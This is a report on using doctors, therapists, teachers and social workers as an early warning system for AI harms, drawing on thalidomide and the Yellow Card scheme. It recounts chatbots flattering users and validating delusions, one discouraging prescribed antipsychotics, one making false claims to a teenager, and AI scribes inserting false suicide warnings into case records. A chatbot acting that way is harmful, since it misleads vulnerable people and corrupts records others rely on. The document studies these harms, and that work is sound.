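# Doctors, Teachers, Lawyers and Social Workers as Early Warning for Harms from AI

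## What is an early warning system, and why look to frontline professionals for one?

An early warning system is an organised way of noticing a new hazard soon enough to limit its harm. Public health agencies run such systems for epidemics, and drug regulators run them for medicines. The Pan American Health Organization's *Early Warning, Alert and Response System* describes detection and an immediate public health response as parts of one mechanism, so a system also needs people ready to act on its warnings. Frontline professionals are one possible source of warnings about harms from artificial intelligence (AI). They include the doctors, therapists, nurses, teachers, social workers and lawyers who deal directly with the people an AI system affects. The idea comes from medicine, where governments began collecting ordinary doctors' observations in response to a drug disaster in the early 1960s.

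### Thalidomide and the Yellow Card

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 as a non-toxic sedative, and the Distillers Company sold it in Britain and Australia as Distaval. Mice survived enormous oral doses, which made the drug look very safe, but *The History of Thalidomide* explains that they survived because they absorbed so little of it. Nobody gave the drug to a pregnant animal before pregnant women took it.

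On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician at Crown Street Women's Hospital in Sydney, delivered a baby with severely malformed arms and a blocked bowel. In seven years of practice he had never seen such a case at the hospital, which handled about 4,000 births a year. He delivered similar babies on 24 May and 8 June. *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an excerpt from Jennifer Vanderbes's history of thalidomide, describes nurses on the ward who had seen a run of miscarriages with odd malformations since the start of the year. They worked out that all the women were McBride's patients and told the night supervisor, Sister Patricia Sparrow, who told him. The medical superintendent, John Newlinds, had found that the hospital's malformation rate was triple the national average. He was pinning the mothers' addresses to a wall map, which he kept secret because pins near a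 nuclear reactor might start a panic.

McBride went through the three mothers' notes and found one drug in all of them, Distaval, which he had given the women himself for nausea. The hospital stopped using it that June. When he telephoned Distillers, the local sales manager thought the theory preposterous, because the drug had been on sale in England for years and he didn't see how such an effect could have gone unnoticed. Head office in London received McBride's warning on 21 November, five months later.

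In Germany, doctors saw signs earlier but took longer to connect them to thalidomide. A Munich gynaecologist described a case in 1959 and could find nothing like it in Bavarian records going back to 1913. By August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had details of 20 cases, and the drug came up in five of them. He dropped the lead because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. In November Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, made the link and warned Grünenthal by telephone and registered letter. According to a history from Sydney University Press, he found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug in early pregnancy. Thalidomide left the German market on 27 November and the British market on 2 December.

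McBride's famous letter to *The Lancet* therefore came too late to stop the drug in Britain. It appeared on 16 December, two weeks after sales there had ended (Jan Vandenbroucke, *Thalidomide*, 2003). McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. In the last paragraph, which UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) reproduces, he asked whether any other doctors had seen the same.

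In 1961 a British doctor who had seen birth defects linked to thalidomide had no official body to report them to. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters and colleagues, 2004) gives an estimate of 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them in the UK. According to the review, the government then set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, whose chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country on 4 May 1964. He asked them to report promptly any untoward condition "which might be the result of drug treatment". Doctors could report a suspicion without proving the cause. Reporting was voluntary and confidential, and ministers promised never to use the reports for discipline or for enquiries about prescribing costs. The scheme became known as Yellow Card after the colour of its reply-paid cards. Up to 100 reports arrived each week in the first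 year, and by 2024 the total had passed one million, according to *Yellow Card Centre Wales' Medicine Safety Day 2024* (All Wales Therapeutics and Toxicology Centre, 2024). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the scheme, which also takes reports on medical devices, a category the agency defines to include AI.

### From observation to action

Dunlop's letter added a missing step to the process that runs from observation to report, signal, investigation and action. Before 1964, often only the manufacturer collected reports, and it had reasons to ignore them. In October 1959 a German neurologist, R. Voss, told Grünenthal he was concerned that thalidomide was damaging his patients' nerves. The firm answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although its representatives had been receiving complaints of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness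 since April.

For AI, the chain might start when a therapist learns that a client stopped taking lithium after a chatbot encouraged the idea. She reports this to a body that collects such cases, and staff there find several similar reports about the same product. Investigators obtain the conversations and medical histories and check whether the chatbot plausibly contributed. If it did, the company changes the product or a regulator requires it to.

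An *adverse event* is a harmful occurrence during or after the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (European Medicines Agency (EMA), 2025), the current international standard for medicines, also separates the event from its cause. If a teenager stops eating after weeks of asking a chatbot for diet advice, that is an adverse event even before anyone knows whether the advice played any part. A *near miss* is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, because it had no effect or someone caught it in time. For example, an AI scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts the notes) might write down ten times the right dose, and the doctor might correct it before signing.

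A *signal* is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or changed risk and justifies investigation. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* allows a signal to come from a single source if the association is likely enough to justify checking. Five clinics that independently describe patients who quit medication on the advice of the same chatbot would probably qualify. A signal does not prove that the risk is real. EMA's *Signal management* lists the possible outcomes of an assessment, including no action, requests for more data, new warnings and urgent restrictions. Most of the serious Yellow Card findings that Metters and colleagues list led to better warnings or changed doses. Sertindole, an antipsychotic, left the market in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac death and returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

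The system can collect reports in two ways. In *spontaneous reporting*, the method Yellow Card uses, the operators wait for people to send in suspected harms. A social worker might fill in a web form about a chatbot that misinformed a client about housing benefit. In *active surveillance*, the operators look for cases themselves. A hospital could search every psychiatric admission record for mentions of chatbots, for example. Active surveillance can also use *sentinel sites*, which are clinics, schools or offices that agree to look for and report every case of a defined kind. One school might log each safeguarding interview in which a pupil's AI companion comes up. In its guidance on monitoring medicines after approval, the US Food and Drug Administration expects more complete data from active methods, but it also lists drawbacks of sentinel sites, including small numbers of patients, higher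 costs and the risk that the chosen sites are unusual.

Spontaneous reports are cruder than that, but drug withdrawals have often relied on them. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available before 330 of the 462 withdrawals, or 71%. The share was 35% for drugs launched between 2000 and 2008, though only 26 of the withdrawn drugs fall in that group. Because the study covers only withdrawn drugs, it doesn't show how many case reports were false alarms. Withdrawal was also slow to follow the reports. The median gap between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it was no shorter for drugs whose first report came soon after launch.

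### What the existing sources of knowledge miss

AI companies test their models before release, monitor them afterwards and read the news. A professional's report is worth collecting only if it adds to what the companies learn in these ways.

Testing before release can miss harms from AI, as it can with drugs. A new medicine may reach the market after trials on as few as 1,500 people, too few to reveal a rare reaction. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that pre-release information cannot fully predict what an AI system will do in the world, because the risk depends on how people use it. OpenAI described an example in 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a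 small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have backed them up, and it released the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reasonably thought the biggest mistake was to let the metrics overrule the testers' impressions.

Long use by vulnerable people is even harder to test. Most test conversations are short, and a company can hardly recruit people close to a breakdown to talk to an unreleased model every night for three months. OpenAI announced safety updates for cases where risk emerges gradually in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

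Company monitoring could in principle catch such cases, since the company holds the *chat log*, the stored record of a person's conversation with a chatbot. But the company generally can't see the rest of the person's life. If a user stops writing, the log looks the same whether they have recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital. Outsiders see even less. Stein and colleagues note that companies screen some of their usage data but have limited incentives to share what they find.

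News reports do cover what happens to people outside their conversations with AI, but editors choose stories for their interest, so they are more likely to run one about a death or a lawsuit than one about a thousand pupils who each learned slightly less algebra. Civil society groups compile databases of AI incidents from public channels, so they also miss harms that never become public. Publicity also distorts what professionals report afterwards. Drug regulators call the rise in reports that follows media coverage or litigation *stimulated reporting*. A jump in the month after a headline may mean only that more people knew what to look for.

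### What a professional adds, and what a professional cannot see

After seven years of deliveries, McBride knew how strange his first case was. He had the training to connect it with a published report that another derivative of glutamic acid could induce abortion. Unlike the sales manager, he saw the outcome, and he had enough patients to compare. A psychotherapist who has treated psychosis for twenty years, or a teacher who has marked the same essay question with eight different classes, is in a similar position with AI. The therapist knows how psychosis usually develops, can tell when a client's story differs, and learns whether the client ended up in hospital.

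Vandenbroucke attributes the discovery partly to how striking the defect was, and almost nobody had seen one before. By contrast, many of the harms people fear from AI, such as deeper depression, weaker writing or a badly prepared court case, were common long before chatbots. Experience helps professionals notice something strange, but it is a poor guide to a 20% rise in a common problem. They may see more cases than usual and have no way to tell from memory whether the increase is real.

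Professionals also lack information that the company has. They rarely see the chat log, so they depend on what the client remembers or chooses to tell them. When Lenz asked the parents of one affected child about new drugs taken during the pregnancy, they listed ten, but not thalidomide. Some women had taken it without knowing, because manufacturers had mixed it into other preparations under other names. Someone who uses a tutoring app or a customer service assistant may likewise not know which company's model is behind it. Even a professional who knows the product often can't tell which version the client used. In the GPT-4o episode, a chatbot's behavior changed while its name stayed the same, so two clients who used it a month apart may have used quite different versions.

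Professionals also don't know the *exposure*, meaning how many people used a system, how much and in what way. Ten cases of a serious harm suggest a much higher risk among 10,000 users than among 100 million. Metters and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate rates from Yellow Cards, since it isn't known how many reactions doctors leave unreported or how many patients took the drug. Wrong exposure data can also lead someone to drop a correct suspicion, as Weicker did in August 1961 when he suspected the right drug but had a false belief about how many Americans were taking it.

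Individual observers can also be wrong or dishonest. McBride went on to falsify data to show that Debendox, another drug for nausea in pregnancy, caused birth defects. Later research found no such effect. Someone who has made a good early observation deserves to be heard, but someone else has to check their claims.

### Workplace tools and products people use by themselves

Professionals meet harms from AI in two quite different situations, and much of what follows depends on which one they are in.

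Sometimes the harm comes from a tool that their own workplace uses, such as a clinic's AI scribe, an AI research assistant that a law firm uses for drafting, or software that summarises case files for a council. The professional can often see the output that went wrong, and the employer has a contract with a supplier and some record of the version and the number of users. Near misses are visible because staff catch them. Awkwardly, the mistake may also be the professional's own, if he signed the note without reading it.

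In other cases the patient, pupil or client uses a product privately, usually a *general-purpose chatbot*, meaning a conversational product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its maker does not sell for one defined purpose. The professional has no contract with the company and no log of the conversations, and may never learn about them unless she asks. But she may be the only person who knows both that the client was using the chatbot and what happened to him afterwards.

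Both situations arose with thalidomide. McBride had given Distaval to his own patients, so the exposure was in his notes, and he identified the drug as the cause about six weeks after the first affected baby. German paediatricians were seeing the children of women who had obtained the drug elsewhere, many without a prescription, and had to reconstruct its use by questioning parents. More than two years passed between the first published case in Germany and Lenz's letter. Other things also slowed the Germans, including Weicker's false lead, but doctors can find the cause much more easily when the exposure is already in their records.

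Some arrangements fall between the two. A school may give every pupil a chatbot account that most of them use at home at night for things other than homework. The school can complain to the supplier and may have a right to the records, but the teacher sees only that a child is tired in class.

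## What have doctors and therapists noticed so far?

Psychiatrists and therapists have published case reports, searched hospital records and answered surveys about their patients' private use of chatbots. Much of this work concerns *AI-associated psychosis*, meaning psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The term is provisional, is not a diagnosis and does not imply a cause. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the university's Karthik Sarma calls the link a "chicken and egg" problem, because the illness might lead to heavy use as easily as heavy use might lead to the illness. Clinicians also notice less dramatic problems. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, even where no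 single chatbot reply looks unsafe.

The strongest evidence about any one patient comes from doctors who have read that patient's chat logs. Searches of patient records cover far more people but in much less detail, and surveys depend on what therapists remember and which of them respond.

### Patients whose chat logs came to light

*You’re Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report from UCSF, describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it to help her find an AI version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier.

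In the chat logs, ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it replied, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that she could talk to her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and she went home after seven days, free of delusions.

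Three months later she went back to hospital with the same delusion. She had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, but her psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had slept little because of air travel. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot. For the first episode, they conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the delusions to form. The logs can't show whether she would have fallen ill that week anyway.

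*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London patient in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights while talking at length to ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. In a transcript he later gave Shah and Morrin, he asked what mania was, and ChatGPT answered that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". But it also told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

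ChatGPT's effect on his treatment is easier to see. Emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements, and he refused the drug, telling staff that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. He accepted it once doctors had detained him under the Mental Health Act. But some weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, he again went against medical advice on olanzapine, so he may simply not have wanted the drug.

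Sometimes the patient's family finds the evidence. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations after a week without sleep. She also had earlier anxiety and depressive symptoms, a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral illness, and she had drunk a lot of highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

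All three patients had hardly slept. Lack of sleep can bring on mania, but it is also one of the first symptoms, and a person can lose sleep by talking to a chatbot all night. The girl recalled staying up for five hours at a time with what she called "a replacement friend". The times of the messages may matter as much as their content, because a doctor who reads the log only for bad replies will miss any harm chatbots do by keeping fragile people awake.

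Doctors have also reported harm from wrong medical advice. Pierre and colleagues cite a 2025 case report of a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, though Shah and Morrin say only that the chatbot "reportedly" suggested it. Bromide is poisonous and can cause psychosis by itself, so the case can be explained without any theory about how conversation affects the mind.

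There are still few publications of this kind. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles, of which seven dealt mainly with psychosis. Counts of published "cases" can also mislead, because some are not individual case reports. For example, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a synthesis of cases, lists an expert letter as Case 21 and a review as Case 22.

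### Searches of medical records

Doctors tend to write up striking patients. To find less striking cases, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched these 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, and found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read those notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and settled on 38 patients whose chatbot use was compatible with harm.

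Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Smaller groups had mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand a diagnosis or feel less lonely.

The 38 cases among 53,974 patients, about seven in 10,000, can't tell us how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. A patient was counted only if he used a chatbot, told a clinician about it, and the clinician wrote it down using one of the 22 spellings. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Character.AI" or "an AI app". Nobody asked the patients systematically. *The Parallel Consultation* also points out that some patients tell a clinician they use a chatbot but leave out what they told it.

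The Danish notes leave out much of patients' chatbot use. Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned chatbots at all, whether as helpful or harmful. Shah and Morrin cite a survey from October 2025 in which over a third of British adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Danish patients may well have used chatbots less in the preceding years, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

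The count could also include some cases that don't belong. The criteria required only that chatbot use *potentially* contributed to symptoms, and asking a chatbot about suicide methods was enough. The researchers could not describe the 38 patients in detail without risking identifying them, so outsiders cannot check the judgements. Mentions of chatbots in the notes rose over the period, but in Aarhus University's *New research* Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write them. He thinks there are many more cases than the study found, and he doesn't present it as proof of cause.

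In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and sorted those cases by hand. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way, such as looking for recipes.

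Of the 28 patients in the first group, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The share was much lower among the neutral users (3 of 17) and the patients with delusions about AI (8 of 28). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. That would matter because a changed habit is easiest to overlook in that phase. However, 24 of the 28 patients in the first group had been in outpatient treatment before. The raters thought the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and in most cases they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms.

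The high share of first episodes may reflect which patients clinicians ask about chatbots. When a young person becomes psychotic for the first time, clinicians look for a trigger and may ask about chatbot use, which they may not do with someone who has had schizophrenia for fifteen years. Bergson and colleagues list this kind of bias among their limitations, along with the single site and a rating system that nobody has validated clinically.

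Their headline rate, 0.013% of patients, has the same weakness as the Danish one. Only 17 patients with psychosis had neutral chatbot use recorded in more than three years, which can't be close to the true number. They write that the rate converges with OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, but the comparison is weak because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over several years and OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in a week. It would help to know how many patients use chatbots, but such estimates are largely absent for clinical populations, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a German study from October 2026.

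### What therapists report when asked

Surveys reach therapists whose patients may never be admitted to a psychiatric hospital. In April 2026, 1,242 psychologists answered an emailed survey, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The invitations went to a random sample of licensed US psychologists, but only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying patient may have been more likely to reply. The association's release gives the number of invitations as more than 22,000, while epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) gives just over 19,700, which fits the 6.3% rate.

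Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said that patients were developing some dependency and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These percentages cover only that group, not all 1,242 psychologists. They also don't measure the share of patients affected, because a psychologist with one dependent patient out of forty counts the same as a colleague with ten.

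In the same group, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills. So more of the psychologists noticed apparent benefits than delusions. The 68% is a little hard to interpret, though, because validation that comforts a lonely person is dangerous to a deluded one, and the question didn't separate these cases.

Psychologists are also far more likely to fear harm from chatbots than to have seen it. Nearly all (97%) thought that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but only 15% think they have seen this happen. General concern is of little use to an early warning system, which needs details of each patient from the psychologists in that 15%.

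The British Psychological Society's poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists also mixes concerns with observations. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported on 30 October that 80% were concerned about clients relying too much on AI and 87% about inaccurate information. Closer to an observation, 76% said that AI was negatively affecting clients' wellbeing. That is five times the American figure for delusions, but "wellbeing" covers nearly anything, and 197 people is a small group.

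Early in 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. The summary in *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (JMIR Publications) instead reports that a third of professionals had met patients who use AI for mental health purposes. That wording changes a potentially alarming finding into an ordinary one. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) describes another survey, in which 72% of 300 European therapists had heard at least one client say in a session that they used AI for mental health purposes, up from 65% a year earlier.

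Journalists have collected more detailed accounts. In January 2026, Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* published what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had told them. More than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and many also mentioned good effects, according to the summary *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Clinicians with a striking case to describe are the most likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how common such emergencies are. The details are more useful, and one account includes the total number of people evaluated. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the previous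 year. The psychiatrist said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

A psychologist at Vanderbilt told the newspaper about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The search of the whole medical centre's records found 28 in over three years. The psychologist may see an unusual number of deluded patients or count more generously than the researchers did, or the notes may omit many cases that a clinician could describe if asked.

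The newspaper's accounts also include a health professional on medication for attention-deficit disorder who believed her dead brother was communicating through digital footprints. She is almost certainly the woman in the UCSF case report, so adding the newspaper's cases to the published ones would count her twice.

### What reached the press, and who noticed first

Press reports are much grimmer than clinicians' accounts. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 concerned a death by suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered is counted ten times. Delusions were the most common harm in the Danish notes, while psychologists in the American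 survey reported dependency more than twice as often as delusions.

Lawsuits explain part of the difference. Of the 45 articles that Chung and colleagues could code for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and families seldom sue over lost sleep. Reporters have one advantage over most clinicians, which is that they often see the conversations themselves. Chat logs or screenshots were the main source for 34 of 61 articles. Press coverage is much weaker on medical history. Only one article relied on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation. Press coverage would tend to leave out details like the stimulant in the UCSF case report and the mushrooms in the London one.

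The articles in that review date only from September 2025 to January 2026, so they can't show who noticed first. A psychiatrist, Østergaard, had the idea earliest, when he hypothesized in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Since then users, and especially their relatives, have written to him with experiences that seemed to support the hypothesis, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

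In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency that blamed chatbots for delusions or paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. OpenAI published its first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy on 29 April, and *Rolling Stone* ran an article on 4 May about people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". *The New York Times*, *Futurism* and *The Wall Street Journal* followed with their own articles in June and July.

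Psychiatrists then began to catch up in their own publications, partly by drawing on news reports. Al-Sibai's *Psychiatrists Warn That Talking to AI Is Leading to Severe Mental Health* described an early review by Allen Frances of Duke University and Luciana Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins, which used academic databases and press articles up to July 2025. On 27 October, OpenAI published its estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish researchers posted their results on 20 November. When Pierre and colleagues wrote up their patient at about the same time, the only earlier case they knew of in the psychiatric literature was the bromide poisoning.

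Clinicians had seen such patients long before those publication dates. The last of the Danish notes dates from 12 June 2025, the day before the first of the *New York Times* articles that Pierre and colleagues cite. At Vanderbilt, clinicians had recorded four of the 28 cases by the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before the *Rolling Stone* article. They may not have thought the chatbot important, since researchers, not the clinicians, classified the notes in 2026. But a colleague in the same hospital with a similar patient had no particular reason to hear about it.

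## What do teachers, social workers and lawyers see?

Teachers, social workers and lawyers meet many people who never reach a psychiatrist, such as a girl whose classmates have passed round a fake nude of her, or a tenant who followed a chatbot's advice into court. Schools keep discipline and safeguarding files, councils keep case files, and courts publish many of their judgments. One researcher has used public judgments to keep a running count of a particular AI error around the world. The evidence on schools and social work still comes mostly from surveys and interviews.

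### Teachers

*Deepfakes* are images, videos or recordings made with AI in which a real person seems to do or say something they never did. Some of the best data on sexual deepfakes in schools come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that has polled American teachers eight times. For *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), CDT surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. In the past school year, 12% of the students and 8% of the teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Both figures were three percentage points lower than a year earlier.

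Students probably hear more because the images circulate among them. According to EdCal, a publication for Californian school administrators, the images usually spread by text or social media, and people in authority may not learn of an incident. Neither percentage measures the number of victims, though, because if one picture spreads through a school of 1,500, any student or teacher there who takes the survey can truthfully say yes.

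Teachers who used AI for many school tasks were much more likely to have heard of a deepfake of any kind (45%) than those who used it for few or none (13%). Laird and colleagues present this as a risk that grows with a school's use of AI, but a teacher planning lessons with a chatbot seems unlikely to cause pupils to make fake pictures of each other. Perhaps teachers who know the technology are better at recognising a fake, or pupils are more willing to tell them about one. In that case the other teachers are missing incidents, and training them would raise the share who have heard of one. Banerji (2026) reports in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many educators still know little about the risk.

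When a school does record a deepfake, it may well file it as something else. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a US think tank, advises schools to work out which existing policies apply, including those on bullying, harassment, sexting, impersonation and Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. That is sensible for dealing with the pupils involved, but a researcher who later searched the school's files for "AI" could miss the case. PBS's *AP report* (2026) describes a Louisiana middle school where AI-generated nudes spread among pupils. The authorities eventually charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight. Anyone who read only the expulsion record might have taken the incident for ordinary violence.

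Some incidents also leave a police record. In the CDT survey, 37 teachers knew of a student who had shared a sexual deepfake of someone at their school, and about nine of them (24%) said the case had gone to law enforcement. Laird and colleagues advise caution in interpreting results from such a small group. Only 10% of teachers said their training had covered whom to tell about such an image.

British figures look much higher, mainly because the questions were broader. Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, reported on a survey that asked headteachers whether anyone had misused or manipulated pupils' images or used them for blackmail. Aidos Protects polled 500 UK headteachers for *In Plain Sight* (2026), and 49% reported misuse, manipulation or attempted extortion. An ordinary photograph copied without permission could count as misuse, so neither result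 shows how often AI was involved. Aidos Protects sells software that disguises pupils' faces in school photographs, which gives it an interest in a high number.

Attachment to companion chatbots is harder for a teacher to see, because there is nothing to pass round. In the CDT survey, 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19% said the same of a romantic relationship. These figures are difficult to use because the questions included friends. If one teenager had an AI boyfriend and told ten friends, all eleven could answer yes. The survey also asked about a harm closer to what a teacher might notice, and 16% of students said that they or someone they knew had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that their studies suffered.

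CDT asked teachers what worried them about such conversations, but its published results don't include how many had seen a pupil become attached to a chatbot. Teachers may not get many chances to find out. In a Common Sense Media survey reported by Education Week (2026), when teenagers discussed AI with teachers, the most common topic was when they could use it for schoolwork. A pupil who mainly hears about AI as possible cheating may not volunteer that she talks to a chatbot every night. Only 11% of teachers in the CDT survey had received any training on how to respond if a student's AI use seemed to harm the student's wellbeing.

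However, schools may have partial records of students' conversations with AI without knowing it. Of the students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% said they used a device or program provided by their school. Nearly nine in ten teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, and this monitoring can include the contents of students' screens. A psychiatrist would usually have to get a record of these conversations from the patient.

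False accusations of cheating are a different problem, because the teacher makes the mistake. An AI-writing detector is software that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays, a teacher who checked 100 honest essays a month would get about two false alarms, and they would look the same as correct ones. The pupil knows he is innocent but can rarely prove it, and protesting may not help because a guilty pupil might protest too.

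This makes false accusations very hard to count. In its survey, CDT asked teachers whether anyone at their school had faced an accusation that "could not be proven or it was later shown" to be wrong. That wording groups guilty pupils whose cheating couldn't be proven with innocent ones. Laird and colleagues report no significant rise in negative consequences for pupils, but the question can't show whether false accusations in particular rose. RAND, a US research organisation, also asked students about the subject in 2025, and Colleges4us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* lists false accusations among students' worries. School files are little help, since they will normally list a pupil who lost marks unfairly as having cheated.

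### Social workers

British councils have adopted AI scribes quickly. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity, reports that 85 local authorities use them for social care. The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society and published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to social care, the institute's researchers spoke to 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

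The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in its comment on the study that almost all the social workers described meaningful benefits. Parker (2026), a member of the Institute's staff, writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. CARE mentions alarming errors, including official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. Interviews with 39 people can establish that such errors happen, but not how often.

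A false note matters because other people rely on it. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* explains that councils use AI scribes to draft statutory assessments as well as case notes. Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she was dead on her feet after her baby was born, and the scribe's summary says that she has thought about ending her life. The social worker approves the summary that evening, after four more visits. The next assessment repeats the error, and a manager who has never met the family reads it and decides whether to start child protection proceedings. By the following review, three documents mention suicidal thoughts and look like separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one mistake.

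Omissions can do as much damage and are harder to spot. If a summary leaves out that an elderly man can't get out of the bath by himself, the council may give him fewer hours of help than he needs. He may never see the note, and the person who sets his hours has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

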